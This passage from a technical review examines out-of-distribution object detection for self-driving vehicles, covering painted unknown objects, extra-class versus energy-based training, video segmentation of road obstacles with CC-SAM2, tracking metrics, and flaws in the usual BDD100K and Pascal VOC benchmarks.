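Part of the gain on Fishyscapes comes from training on similar scenes. LostAndFound was filmed in the same country and with the same camera setup as Cityscapes. When Ilyas and colleagues added Cityscapes to the training data, Grounding DINO's AP on LostAndFound rose by 4.3 points, while its results on the other two sets hardly changed. Adding 2,000 BDD100K images contributed about one more point. Footage from the vehicle's own camera and region is therefore likely to be the most useful for painting.

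### The cost for known classes

The extra class lowers mAP on known classes by up to about 2 points. On nuImages, mAP fell from 40.4 to 38.8 with the ResNet-50, from 50.8 to 49.1 with the Swin-L, and from 47.2 to 45.8 for Grounding DINO.

AP fell unevenly across classes, by 0.9 points for pedestrians and 1.2 for cars, but by 3.2 for trailers and 3.5 for bicycles. Painting over known objects had removed more than a third of the bicycle labels. Buses are also rare in nuImages, but SynOE-OD never painted over them, and their AP fell by only 0.7 points. Repainting only common classes and empty road can probably avoid much of the loss.

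Training longer involves a similar trade-off. Over four passes through the data, the ResNet-50 detector's mAP on known classes rose from about 34 to 41, while its AP on LostAndFound fell from 36.1% to 27.5%. Its AP on RoadObstacle and RoadAnomaly fell by about 2 points each. Choosing when to stop training by known-class mAP alone would therefore sacrifice some ability to find unknown objects. A separate validation set with unknown objects could be used to measure this loss.

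### What the painted objects need

Accurate labels matter most. When Ilyas and colleagues kept the original boxes instead of using those from Grounding DINO, AP fell from 46.9% to 1.3% on RoadObstacle and from 29.3% to 1.9% on LostAndFound. The mAP on known classes changed by less than a point, so that metric would not have revealed the problem.

The measure may exaggerate this collapse. If the generator paints a tyre of 60 by 60 pixels inside a box of 128 by 128 pixels, the IoU between the original box and the tyre is 0.22. A detector that learns to draw such loose boxes scores zero at every threshold, even if it reacts to every tyre. Some of the original boxes also contain no new object.

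Checking the labels also protects the known classes. The generator was supposed to replace 9,952 cars, but it painted 1,307 of them as cars again. Restoring their car labels raised AP for cars from 51.0% to 54.7%.

Another experiment found that leaving objects unlabelled in the training images harmed detection far more than removing them. It used the 20 words on the 90-word list that also describe objects in the test sets. Removing those objects from the training images lowered the ResNet-50 detector's AP on RoadAnomaly only from 26.0% to 25.8%, while leaving them in without labels (about 2,700 objects) lowered it to 20.0%. For Grounding DINO, AP fell from 29.3% to 28.4% when the objects were removed and to 20.1% when they were left unlabelled.

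This table shows that the ResNet-50 detector needs few painted objects in training. The first column gives the share of training images that keep their painted objects, and the total number of images is the same in every row.

| Edited images kept | mAP on known classes | LostAndFound AP (%) | RoadAnomaly AP (%) | RoadObstacle AP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40.4 | 5.2 | 2.4 | 12.0 |
| 25% | 40.0 | 29.9 | 26.1 | 46.4 |
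| 50% | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.2 | 48.2 |
| 70% | 39.2 | 31.0 | 25.5 | 48.1 |
| 100% | 38.7 | 32.2 | 26.0 | 48.7 |

Using a quarter of the edited images gives most of the benefit and lowers mAP by 0.4 points. This is a good starting point for a builder who must keep accuracy on known objects high.

The choice of words matters less. Removing the 20 words that overlap with the test sets lowered the ResNet-50 detector's AP by at most 1.5 points. Grounding DINO lost 3.6 points on LostAndFound without those words and 4.1 without 20 unrelated ones, such as "lamp" and "printer". The loss therefore seems to come from reduced variety, and the detector doesn't need to see a painted example of each hazard.

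This doesn't mean the detector can find objects it has never encountered in any form, because the DINO-DETR detectors started from weights trained on MS-COCO, whose labelled classes include sheep, cows and dogs. The row with no painted objects shows that this pretraining is not enough by itself. But the painted objects may work partly by preserving or reviving what the detector learned from MS-COCO, so a detector trained from scratch might benefit less.

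The name of the extra class also affects a detector that takes text as input. Changing the name from "OOD" to "anomaly" raised Grounding DINO's AP on RoadAnomaly from 21.4% to 26.9%, although results on LostAndFound got slightly worse. The text encoder captures little meaning from "OOD", so the detector has to learn the concept from scratch.

### The dispute over an extra class

SynOE-OD's success contradicts earlier advice. When Du and colleagues trained STUD's distilled objects as an extra class instead of using the energy loss, AUROC on BDD100K fell from 85.67% to 59.40% with MS-COCO and from 75.67% to 56.25% with nuImages. Both results are worse than the plain energy score's, which uses no unknown examples. They attribute this to the extra class making objects harder to classify. Yet mAP on the known classes didn't fall; it was 30.8, slightly above STUD's 30.5.

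Isaac-Medina and Breckon object to the extra class for a different reason. They argue that a detector trained this way might learn what the generated objects look like and fail on real ones that look quite different, but they didn't test this.

A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose an unknown training object has a logit of 4 for "pedestrian" and 0 for "unknown", with the other logits negligible. Its classification loss is 4.02. Training can reduce the loss to 0.02 by raising the "unknown" logit to 8 and leaving "pedestrian" at 4. If a deer shares the features that produced the pedestrian logit but not those that raised the "unknown" logit, its logits remain 4 and 0, and the detector still calls it a pedestrian with a probability of 0.98. Training with the energy loss can only lower the known logits, because there is no "unknown" logit to raise, and this also lowers the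 deer's "pedestrian" logit.

How often this goes wrong should depend on how varied the examples are. STUD's averages probably vary less than the original objects. An extra class could learn to recognise these averages and hardly respond to real objects, which would explain an AUROC close to chance. SynOE-OD's examples are whole objects of up to 90 kinds, so its extra class has to respond to what a tyre, a sofa and a deer have in common. These examples also pass through the entire detector as images, so earlier layers can adapt to them.

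VOS provides some support for this explanation. Its synthetic vectors come from the edges of all the known classes and are probably more varied than STUD's averages. With these vectors, training with an extra class gave an AUROC of 85.91% on BDD100K with MS-COCO, only about a point below the 86.87% from the loss on energy. FPR95 was clearly worse, at 52.98% against 44.27%. An extra class can therefore work moderately well even on feature vectors, so the collapse in STUD's test reflects the pairing of an extra class with STUD's vectors more than a general weakness of extra classes.

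STUD's AUROC covers only boxes that the detector has already drawn, while SynOE-OD's AP also rises when the detector finds objects that would otherwise have no box. An extra class could be the worse of the two ways to score existing boxes and still be worthwhile because it trains the detector to draw new ones.

Two other methods that paint unknown objects show what happens without this full training.

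| Method | Unknown examples | Does the detector learn to box them? | What marks a box as unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| STUD | Averaged features from video | No | Energy |
| SyncOOD | Painted objects, boxes from SAM | No | A small added network |
| Dream-Box | Painted objects, original boxes | In the first stage only | Energy |
| SynOE-OD | Painted objects, boxes from Grounding DINO | Yes | An extra class |

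*Can OOD Object Detectors Learn from Foundation Models?* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) introduces SyncOOD. It uses GPT-4 to suggest objects that resemble each known class in use and size, such as a mannequin or a scarecrow for a person. Stable Diffusion paints them in place of the known objects, so the background can't be used to tell the two apart, and SAM tightens the bounding boxes. SyncOOD then keeps the painted objects whose features are similar, but not too similar, to those of the object they replaced. A three-layer network learns to separate these from known objects using the detector's features. The detector itself is unchanged, so its mAP on known classes stays the same and it ignores as many objects as before.

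SyncOOD also cannot reliably catch a car repainted as another car. Ilyas and colleagues point out that such a car overlaps the original box well and can pass the similarity filter. It would then enter the training data as an unknown object.

Isaac-Medina and Breckon's Dream-Box is closer to SynOE-OD. It trains the first stage of a Faster R-CNN to propose the painted objects, but it doesn't train the second stage's class and box predictions on them, to protect the known classes. Its prompts describe impossible versions of known objects, such as a transparent car that looks both solid and liquid. A variant adds random noise to the embedding of the class name instead.

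On Pascal VOC, Dream-Box did slightly worse than even the plain energy score, which had an FPR95 of 56.89%. FPR95 would not count any additional objects found, so this result doesn't show that training the first stage is useless. Dream-Box also keeps the original boxes without checking them. In the published examples, one painted bus still looks like a bus and a dog disappears completely. SynOE-OD's label experiments suggest that such errors could hurt performance considerably.

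None of these papers compares an extra class with the loss on energy using the same painted objects, the same boxes and full training for both. Anyone with a working set of painted images could make that comparison by changing only the loss. The test should report both recall and FPR95, since one option may do better on recall and the other on FPR95.

### Training the detector to draw fewer boxes

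The opposite approach is to train the detector to ignore unknown objects. *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this to prevent false labels, such as a "pedestrian" that triggers unnecessary emergency braking. The researchers start with about 2,000 photographs of objects that resemble the known classes but don't belong to them, and remove any that contain known objects. They then train a YOLOv10 detector for 20 more passes on its original data and the new photographs, treating everything in the new photographs as background.

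On BDD100K, they counted the boxes the detector drew on two sets of images without known objects. One set has objects similar to the known classes, and the other has less similar objects.

| Detector | Boxes, similar objects | Boxes, distant objects | Reduction overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 708 | 641 | – |
| Original with nearest-neighbour filter | 297 | 290 | 56% |
| Further training | 145 | 136 | 79% |
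| Further training with nearest-neighbour filter | 78 | 83 | 88% |

The 88% reduction in false detections comes from both the further training and a filter that discards boxes whose features are far from the training data. The further training alone reduces them by 79%. The chosen version lowers mAP on known classes by about one point and, without the filter, adds no computation in the vehicle.

This test counts every box with a known label as an error, so the ideal detector for it draws no boxes on unknown objects. Drawing no box avoids mislabeling a deer as a "pedestrian", but it can also remove the only sign that something is there. In an extended version of the work, He and colleagues trained the detector on small numbers of horse images. It then mistook fewer horses for pedestrians, but it also drew substantially fewer boxes on horse images overall.

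The nearest-neighbour filter is easier to adapt, because the system can report the boxes it flags, instead of discarding them, as unknown obstacles. The further training stops the detector from drawing these boxes, which leaves none to report. It also works directly against SynOE-OD, whose detectors got much worse when some painted objects had no labels.

Suppressing boxes makes sense for objects that a vehicle can safely ignore, such as a statue on the pavement or a person on a billboard. It could also suit a vehicle in which another sensor, such as lidar, detects obstacles independently. The training photographs should leave out anything that could lie or stand on the road. Before adopting such a detector, a builder should compare how many obstacles in a dataset like RoadObstacle get no box before and after the training.

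## Finding road obstacles over several frames

Applying a threshold to each box separately gives about one false alarm per frame, but the camera usually films an obstacle for many frames before the vehicle reaches it. A network can use those frames by carrying information from each one to the next, or a tracker can combine the results of a single-frame method. Both approaches use video while the vehicle is driving, unlike STUD, which uses several frames only in training.

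### Scoring every pixel

Most research on obstacles in video works with pixels instead of boxes. A semantic segmentation network gives each pixel a score for every known class, such as road, car or building. Anomaly segmentation combines these into one anomaly score per pixel, which is higher when the pixel looks less like any known class. It then flags the pixels above a threshold and counts each connected group of them as one object. The method misses an obstacle if all of its pixels fall below the threshold.

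Some papers use "anomaly" for things other than unknown objects. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses it only for unusual examples of known classes, such as an odd type of vehicle. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (Huang, Berrio and colleagues, 2025) notes that surveys of video methods often use it for abnormal behaviour, such as traffic violations. A search for "video anomaly detection" will therefore return many papers on events instead of unknown objects.

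FPR95 also changes, because the positive class is now *obstacle* instead of *known*. It is the share of non-obstacle pixels that the method wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of obstacle pixels. Lower is still better, but the figures aren't comparable with those for boxes.

### How class-conditioned SAM 2 uses earlier frames

SAM 2 is a pretrained model that outlines objects in a video and follows them from frame to frame, without naming them. In *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation*, Rai, Karthik and colleagues (2025) added a decoder that produces one mask for each known class. They trained only this decoder, using German street videos without road obstacles. The result is class-conditioned SAM 2, or CC-SAM2.

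1. The image encoder turns the new frame into a feature map.
2. Attention layers combine this map with a memory bank, which holds compressed results from earlier frames.
3. The new decoder gives each pixel a score fₖ for every known class k.
4. The obstacle score of the pixel is S = −maxₖ fₖ.
5. A memory encoder compresses the masks and adds them to the memory bank for the next frame.

If a pixel on the tarmac scores 6 for "road" and a pixel on the crate scores at most 1 for any class, their obstacle scores are −6 and −1, so the crate pixel ranks higher. Like the energy score, the obstacle score uses the overall level of the class scores, which softmax discards.

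CC-SAM2 depends heavily on its trained decoder. When Rai and colleagues used CLIP instead of the decoder to classify SAM 2's outlines, FPR95 on one test set was 73.7%, compared with 3.7% for CC-SAM2.

### Four sets of road videos

Rai and colleagues adapted three existing sets of road videos and built a fourth, Apolloscape Road-Obstacle (AsRO), from Chinese driving footage.

| Test set | Country | Frames | Average frames per video | Obstacles |
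|---|---|---|---|---|
| LostAndFound | Germany | 1,779 | 149 | 37 types, mostly small |
| SOS | Germany | 1,004 | 56 | 13 types, such as bags, balls and scooters |
| LidarSOD | India | 2,421 | 195 | Nine types, such as stones, bricks and dogs |
| AsRO | China | 12,480 | 1,193 | Traffic cones, poles, tricycles and dustbins |

AsRO is by far the largest, but its obstacles are ordinary street objects missing from the label list. A developer could add traffic cones to the known classes, but could not add every kind of fallen cargo.

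*Two Video Data Sets for Tracking and Retrieval of Out of Distribution Objects* (Maag, Chan and colleagues, 2022) presents SOS (Street Obstacle Sequences). Its videos show a vehicle approaching each obstacle from 20 metres away, filmed at 25 frames per second, with every eighth frame labelled. The average video lasts about 18 seconds. If it shows only the approach, the vehicle was moving at roughly walking pace, so SOS provides little evidence about detection at motorway speeds.

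Rai and colleagues also removed the smallest obstacles, those under 225 pixels (about 15 by 15) in SOS and LostAndFound and under 100 pixels in LidarSOD. Many of these were probably far away, where detection matters most for a fast vehicle.

### Measuring consistency

Rai and colleagues measure how steadily a method flags an obstacle with video consistency (VC). It looks only at pixels that belong to an obstacle in every frame of a clip:

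VC = pixels flagged in every frame / pixels on an obstacle in every frame

Suppose a crate covers the same 100 pixels in three frames. If a method flags the same 80 of them in every frame, its VC is 80%. If it flags all 100 in two frames and none in the third, its VC is zero.

Flagging the whole image would give a perfect VC, so Rai and colleagues also compute VC for the background and take the harmonic mean of the two:

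VC* = 2 · VC(obstacle) · VC / (VC(obstacle) + VC)

A method that flags everything has a background VC of zero, and therefore a VC* of zero.

VC* has two weaknesses. It compares fixed positions in the image, although an obstacle moves and grows as the vehicle approaches. If a small obstacle shifts by its own width between two frames, its pixels in the two frames don't overlap and it doesn't count. VC* also seems to depend heavily on the threshold. On SOS, the energy score had a VC* of zero despite a pixel AUROC of 95%, while the highest logit had a VC* of 60% with an AUROC of 97%.

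### Where video methods win

The next table compares CC-SAM2 with the best single-frame result for each measure. Pixel AP is average precision over pixels, and object F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall for whole objects. All figures are percentages, with CC-SAM2 first.

| Test set | FPR95 | Pixel AP | Object F1 | VC* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LostAndFound | 6.22 / 22.81 | 57.83 / 43.01 | 14.70 / 46.67 | 54.15 / 52.11 |
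| SOS | 3.69 / 7.67 | 79.24 / 86.19 | 28.14 / 31.97 | 43.27 / 60.21 |
| LidarSOD | 25.56 / 26.14 | 14.00 / 5.10 | 3.25 / 14.90 | 40.48 / 37.81 |
| AsRO | 3.90 / 64.62 | 2.13 / 0.72 | 0.48 / 0.47 | 8.28 / 1.62 |

The comparison slightly favours single-frame methods, because each of their figures can come from a different method. CC-SAM2 still has the lowest FPR95 on all four sets. Its lead is largest on the long AsRO videos, where Rai and colleagues tested only two single-frame methods.

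Single-frame methods are better at finding whole objects on the other three sets, by a wide margin on LostAndFound and LidarSOD. Finding whole objects matters more for driving than the pixel scores, because a vehicle has to respond to objects. On SOS, even the best VC* comes from a single-frame method, which uses the highest logit much like CC-SAM2 but has no memory.

It isn't clear how much of CC-SAM2's advantage comes from its memory. SAM 2's encoder learned from millions of masks, while the single-frame methods start from a network pretrained on ImageNet. Rai and colleagues didn't test CC-SAM2 with one frame, which would have separated the two effects. Their two other video baselines had FPR95s of 54% and 62% on LidarSOD, far worse than the best single-frame method, so using several frames doesn't guarantee better results.

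Other single-frame results on SOS are better still. Maag and colleagues' original baseline had an FPR95 of 1.26%, with the small obstacles included. Varghese, Hueger and Maag (2026), in *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation*, reached 0.22% by using SAM 2 to find the road. They prompt SAM 2 with three points on the road, two points higher up that are not road, and a box around the lower 70% of the image. A pixel's obstacle score is 1 minus SAM 2's confidence that the pixel is road. Removing the box lowered pixel AP from 93% to 19%.

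Figures from different papers are only loosely comparable. For example, RbA, a single-frame method that flags pixels with low scores for all known classes, has an FPR95 of 7.67% on SOS in Rai and colleagues' table, but an entry based on RbA has 0.33% on the public leaderboard of the *Obstacle Sequence Challenge*.

### Why more frames can hurt

Rai and colleagues also varied the number of frames that CC-SAM2 receives on SOS.

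| Frames | FPR95 (%) | Pixel AP (%) | Object F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.48 | 65.29 | 26.26 |
| 4 | 2.71 | 42.63 | 25.64 |
| 8 | 6.13 | 16.92 | 2.71 |

Choosing four frames gives the best FPR95 but loses about a third of the pixel AP. FPR95 describes a single, lenient threshold, while AP also covers the stricter thresholds that a vehicle would probably use.

All the results get worse with eight frames. Rai and colleagues attribute this to using only the labelled frames, about three per second, so neighbouring frames have little in common. Eight such frames span 2.2 seconds, in which a vehicle at 30 metres per second travels 67 metres. They expect more frames to help at a higher frame rate, but haven't tested this. Their explanation is less convincing if the SOS vehicle really moved at walking pace, because successive labelled frames would then be less than half a metre apart. The memory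 may also carry an early mistake into later frames, or the decoder may perform poorly on longer clips because it was trained on pairs of frames.

The smaller differences may be partly due to chance, since CC-SAM2 with two frames has a pixel AP of 65% in this experiment but 79% in the main results. The fall to 17% is too large for chance to explain.

### Few flagged pixels belong to obstacles

Obstacles fill only about 0.02% of the pixels in AsRO, so at an FPR95 of 3.9%, false positives still far outnumber obstacle pixels. The 0.02% is inferred from a test with random scores, whose average precision equals the share of obstacle pixels.

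An AsRO frame has 9.2 million pixels, of which about 1,800 belong to obstacles. A threshold that catches 95% of the obstacle pixels flags about 1,740 of them, along with 3.9% of all other pixels, which is about 358,000. Only 0.5% of the flagged pixels are therefore on an obstacle. The same calculation for the other sets shows how much this percentage depends on the share of obstacle pixels.

| Test set | Obstacle pixels | FPR95 of CC-SAM2 | Flagged pixels on an obstacle |
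|---|---|---|---|
| LostAndFound | 0.73% | 6.22% | 10% |
| SOS | 0.89% | 3.69% | 19% |
| LidarSOD | 0.39% | 25.56% | 1.4% |
| AsRO | 0.02% | 3.90% | 0.5% |

FPR95 is almost the same on SOS and AsRO, but a flagged pixel is about 40 times more likely to be on an obstacle in SOS than in AsRO. A stricter threshold would help only a little on AsRO, where precision averages 2.13% over all recall levels.

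Ignoring everything except the road helps more. In SOS, obstacles fill 0.21% of the whole image but 0.89% of the road area, the only part that counts in the test. In a vehicle, the system has to find the road itself, and a segmentation network may leave a hole in the road where the obstacle lies. In *Have We Ever Encountered This Before?*, Shoeb, Chan and colleagues (2023) therefore fill gaps in the road mask before discarding everything outside it. An obstacle at the edge of the road may not leave a closed hole, so this method can still discard it.

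### Requiring an alarm in three successive frames

A simpler way to use several frames is to wait until the detector has flagged the same object in three frames in a row. Trackers for known objects have long used similar rules. *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking* (2016) uses a probationary period for new tracks to avoid following false detections. Its successor, *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking with a Deep Association Metric* (2017), deletes any new track that isn't matched to a detection in each of its first three frames.

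If each known box had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm in every frame, the chance of three in a row would be 0.05³, or 0.0125%. Requiring three in a row would then reduce the 37,000 false alarms per hour at 10 frames per second to about 93.

But real errors often repeat from one frame to the next. Suppose a known object that triggers a false alarm in one frame has a 90% chance of doing so again in the next. The chance of three in a row is then 5% × 0.9 × 0.9, or 4.05%, which leaves about 30,000 false alarms per hour.

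Varghese and colleagues' method made such errors on SOS, repeatedly flagging the vehicle's own bonnet, manhole covers, lane markings and road edges. The bonnet is in every frame, so no waiting period would remove it. They instead filter each frame separately, dropping large regions that touch the bottom of the image and any region under 200 pixels. This raised object F1 on SOS from 2.9% to 23.0%, although the 200-pixel minimum can also remove distant obstacles.

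A depth check then raised F1 to 33.7%. A second pretrained model estimates the depth of each pixel, and the method compares the median depth of a flagged region with that of the road around it. The method discards regions that are level with the road, such as manhole covers, but this can also remove flat debris.

The three-frame rule also delays correct alarms. At 10 frames per second, waiting for two more frames takes 0.2 seconds, in which a vehicle at 30 metres per second travels 6 metres. The delay grows if the detector misses the obstacle in one of those frames, because the count then starts again. A rule that accepts any three alarms in five frames is less affected by missed frames. The next table compares the two rules over five frames, assuming independent errors, a 5% false-alarm rate and a detector that flags the obstacle in 76% of frames. The 76% is the rate at which PLUM flagged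 boxes on objects from MS-COCO.

| Rule | Obstacles reported within five frames | Known objects falsely reported |
|---|---|---|
| Three alarms in a row | 65% | 0.04% |
| Any three alarms in five frames | 91% | 0.12% |

Misses also repeat from one frame to the next, so neither rule would do as well on the road. Misses are especially likely at long range. On CARLA-WildLife, a set of simulated driving videos that Maag and colleagues also published, object F1 was 51% at 4 to 8 metres, 37% at 20 to 40 metres and 12% at 40 to 65 metres. A vehicle travelling at 30 metres per second covers 65 metres in 2.2 seconds.

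Long gaps in detection can be more dangerous than a low average detection rate. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) simulated a car that randomly failed to detect the vehicle it was following. Collisions fell as the detection rate rose to about 75% of frames, but not beyond that. The length of the gaps had a much larger effect, and with short gaps the car could avoid a collision even when its average detection rate was low. The experiment used a known object, but the same reasoning applies to an unknown one, such as a crate. A test should therefore record the longest run of frames in which the system misses each obstacle, as well as the average recall.

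### Tracking unknown objects

A persistence rule needs a tracker to decide which flagged regions in successive frames show the same object. Maag and colleagues match regions that overlap enough or have centres close together, and use linear regression to bridge frames where a region briefly disappears. The method needs no training. On SOS, it tracked 3 of the 26 obstacles in less than 20% of their frames.

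The usual measure for trackers is multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA):

MOTA = 1 − (missed objects + false objects + identity switches) / labelled objects

The counts cover all frames, and an identity switch means the tracker treats one object as two. With 30 misses, 90 false objects and 2 switches for 100 labelled appearances, MOTA is −0.22. FPR95 is a poor guide to these errors, as the leaderboard of the Obstacle Sequence Challenge shows. The challenge's second test set, WOS, contains moving objects such as dogs, balls and skateboards.

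| Method | FPR95 on SOS (%) | MOTA on SOS | MOTA on WOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original baseline | 1.30 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| RbA | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| DaCUP | 0.17 | −1.34 | −2.26 |
| UNO-SAM2 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.37 |

DaCUP has the lowest FPR95 in the table but makes 2.34 tracking errors for every labelled obstacle. An SOS frame has about 480,000 road pixels, so 0.17% of them is still about 800 pixels, enough for several small false objects. UNO-SAM2 has the best MOTA, but Varghese and colleagues point out that it also uses future frames, which a moving vehicle doesn't have.

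Varghese and colleagues' tracker uses only past and current frames. Its MOTA was −0.03 on both datasets, despite the good pixel scores. They attribute the poor tracking on WOS to objects moving so fast that their outlines no longer overlap from one frame to the next.

In *WayPOP*, Mohan, Luz and colleagues (2026) test tracking on a larger scale. They inserted about 670 different 3D models into real driving videos from five cameras, giving 980 unknown objects. The inserted objects stand still, so the test is easier than WOS in that respect. Even so, the best method scored only 25.5 out of 100 for keeping the same identity on each unknown object over time and across cameras. With perfect outlines, the same tracker reached 61.6, so better segmentation alone would not solve the problem. On the front camera alone, trackers that compare appearance did better than one that relies on motion (22.9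 against 16.6 with the same RbA outlines).

### Searching recordings for similar obstacles

Tracking also helps find unknown objects in recorded video. Maag and colleagues crop each flagged region, compute its features with an image classifier and group similar crops into clusters. A developer can then look through a cluster of scooters, for example, without having labelled any. Keeping only objects tracked over at least ten frames reduced the number of SOS crops from 1,437 to 888 and the average number of object types per cluster from 2.5 to 1.8.

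Shoeb and colleagues let the developer search by text. They discard tracks shorter than ten frames, then use CLIP to compare crops from the remaining tracks with a query such as "dog". They rank each track by its best-matching crop, so one clear view is enough to retrieve the full sequence.

Builders can use this search as a practical source of real unknown objects for tuning and testing. Waiting for ten frames does no harm in a recording, but a vehicle moving at 30 metres per second with a camera running at 10 frames per second would travel 27 metres between the first frame and the tenth. The search can only return objects that the single-frame method flagged, so a test set built this way would leave out the obstacles that the method misses completely.

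## Testing a method and comparing it with the others

Most published results for unknown boxes come from one benchmark, which Du and colleagues released with VOS in 2022. It lets a builder compare many methods with little effort. But its faults affect how the methods rank and hide most of the missed objects, so a driving system also needs its own test.

### How the usual benchmark works

A detector first learns the known classes of BDD100K or Pascal VOC. It then runs on validation images from the same dataset and on images from MS-COCO or OpenImages, which Du and colleagues checked by hand for known classes. Every box in the validation images counts as known, and every box in the other images as unknown.

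Nobody has to label the unknown objects, so the benchmark takes little work to build, but it doesn't check what a box contains. Montoya and colleagues give an example in which the detector misses the camels in a photograph and wrongly reports a car. A method that flags the "car" gets full credit and is not penalized for the missed camels.

The benchmark has far more known boxes than unknown ones. When Lee and colleagues ran it, BDD100K gave 206,339 known boxes, while MS-COCO gave 2,382 unknown boxes and OpenImages gave 1,312. With Pascal VOC, there were 17,155 known boxes, 1,216 unknown boxes from MS-COCO and 2,171 from OpenImages.

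### Thirteen methods on BDD100K

Lee and colleagues compared thirteen methods on BDD100K, using a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone. In each cell, the first figure is for MS-COCO and the second for OpenImages.

| Family | Method | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class output | MSP | 80.77 / 79.04 | 75.85 / 77.10 |
| Class output | ODIN | 62.80 / 59.45 | 74.43 / 76.20 |
| Class output | Energy score | 60.03 / 55.95 | 77.47 / 79.23 |
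| Distance | Gram matrices | 60.93 / 77.55 | 74.93 / 59.38 |
| Distance | Mahalanobis | 56.97 / 59.45 | 88.09 / 87.06 |
| Distance | ViM | 45.80 / 46.95 | 90.44 / 90.66 |
| Distance | Nearest neighbours | 42.53 / 39.41 | 90.11 / 90.83 |
| Distance | PLUM | 24.35 / 13.87 | 95.07 / 97.51 |
| Trained monitor | SAFE | 23.85 / 13.95 | 92.02 / 95.28 |
| Retrained detector | GAN synthesis | 57.03 / 50.61 | 78.82 / 81.25 |
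| Retrained detector | Generalized ODIN | 57.27 / 50.17 | 85.22 / 87.18 |
| Retrained detector | CSI | 47.10 / 37.06 | 84.09 / 87.99 |
| Retrained detector | VOS | 45.88 / 37.00 | 86.50 / 88.73 |

ViM, the only method here not covered in earlier sections, combines the logits with a measure of how much of the feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training data. Most of the post-hoc methods scored the same boxes, but VOS scored boxes from its own detector. The figures for Gram matrices, Generalized ODIN, CSI and GAN synthesis come from the VOS paper.

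Scores computed from activations do better here than scores computed from the class output. All the activation-based scores except Gram matrices have an AUROC of at least 87%, while none of the class-output scores reaches 80%. Nearest neighbours does about as well as VOS and needs no retraining.

The advantage shown in the table does not always hold, because using activations helps only if the layer and the threshold suit the detector. With Pascal VOC as known data, Mahalanobis had an AUROC of only 58% on MS-COCO, compared with 84% for energy and 85% for nearest neighbours. PLUM, also a Mahalanobis distance, reached 91% on the same boxes by using an earlier layer and comparing boxes of similar size.

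Changing the detector can also eliminate a method's advantage. Using a Deformable DETR trained on BDD100K and tested with MS-COCO, Lee and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 54.77% for SIREN with nearest neighbours and 54.08% for nearest neighbours without SIREN's training. Du had reported an 11-point gain for the same pairing. On Pascal VOC, SIREN still had a large advantage in Lee's test, with 64.03% against 94.66%.

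Differences of a point or less mean little. On MS-COCO, SAFE's lead over PLUM in FPR95 is 12 boxes out of 2,382, and PLUM's lead on OpenImages is one box.

### Why STUD's results don't fit in the table

The softmax baseline, MSP, has an FPR95 of 90.11% in STUD's test on BDD100K with MS-COCO and 80.77% in the table, so the two tests are not equally hard. STUD's FPR95 of 52.18% is therefore not enough to rank it behind VOS and nearest neighbours, which have lower FPR95s in the table.

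STUD's benchmark shares its name with the usual one but uses different classes and images. STUD's detector has eight known classes, while the detector in the table also includes traffic lights and traffic signs among its known classes. Du and colleagues took STUD's known boxes from 39,973 validation images, compared with 10,000 in the usual benchmark, and selected 1,914 MS-COCO images to suit the shorter class list. Their second unknown set is nuImages instead of OpenImages.

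Even the choice of backbone can produce a gap this large. In STUD's own test, replacing ResNet-50 with RegNetX-4.0GF lowered the FPR95 of MSP from 90.11% to 80.09%, although mAP rose by only one point.

FPR95 is this sensitive because the least familiar 5% of known boxes determine the threshold. Suppose a detector keeps more doubtful boxes, such as distant cars with a confidence just above 0.4. The alarm threshold then has to drop to accept 95% of the known boxes. More unknown boxes are accepted too, so FPR95 rises even though the unknown objects haven't changed.

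Measuring each method against its own baseline doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on the baseline chosen. Relative to MSP, STUD lowers FPR95 by 38 points and VOS by 35, which makes them look similar. Relative to the energy score, STUD lowers it by 26 points and VOS by 14, which makes STUD look far better. A proper comparison would require training both on the same images and classes and testing them on the same unknown objects.

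### Known objects among the unknown ones

The benchmark assumes that images in the unknown sets contain no known objects. Wu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, tested this on the OpenImages set with a pretrained detector that recognises more than 500 classes. The pretrained detector found known objects in 104 of the 1,852 images (5.6%), but these objects made up 13.77% of everything the BDD100K detector found in the set and 12.75% of what the Pascal VOC detector found. Detectors are good at finding cars, so a few images with cars contribute many boxes.

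Montoya and colleagues inspected the images by eye and found similar errors. In the unknown sets for Pascal VOC, 106 images showed people or parts of people, and 142 showed dining tables, often under a plate of food that was the only labeled object.

When a method correctly accepts one of these cars as known, the benchmark counts an error. If c is the share of known objects among the "unknown" boxes, t is the FPR95 on truly unknown objects, and the method accepts 95% of the known ones, then

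measured FPR95 = 0.95c + (1 − c)t

With c at 13.77%, the measured FPR95 would be 13% for a perfect method, 22% for a method with a true value of 10%, and 65% for one with a true value of 60%. The error is largest for the best methods, and it makes the differences between methods look smaller than they are.

In tests by Wu and colleagues, the mislabelled images raised FPR95 by 5.58 points for BDD100K and 9.85 for Pascal VOC. This effect must vary between detectors, because some published results on OpenImages are well below 13%, such as BAM's 8.52% with a ResNet-101.

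Image classification had the same problem earlier. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of several popular test sets and found that in some sets, more than half of the images contained known classes. In one photograph of a flying fox, a strong classifier recognised the oranges behind the animal, which counted as an error. A weaker classifier missed the oranges and mistook the animal for a squirrel monkey, but was scored as correct because its confidence was low.

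The known images have the opposite error. Wu and colleagues estimate that 1,652 of the 10,000 BDD100K validation images contain unknown objects, and that the full set has 8,129 unknown objects and 185,945 known ones. Unknown objects would then make up 4.2% of the total, and the benchmark counts every alarm on them as false. If the detector drew a box around each unknown object, correct alarms would use up most of a perfect method's 5% allowance for false alarms. A weaker method has to loosen its threshold to stay within the allowance, which raises its FPR95.

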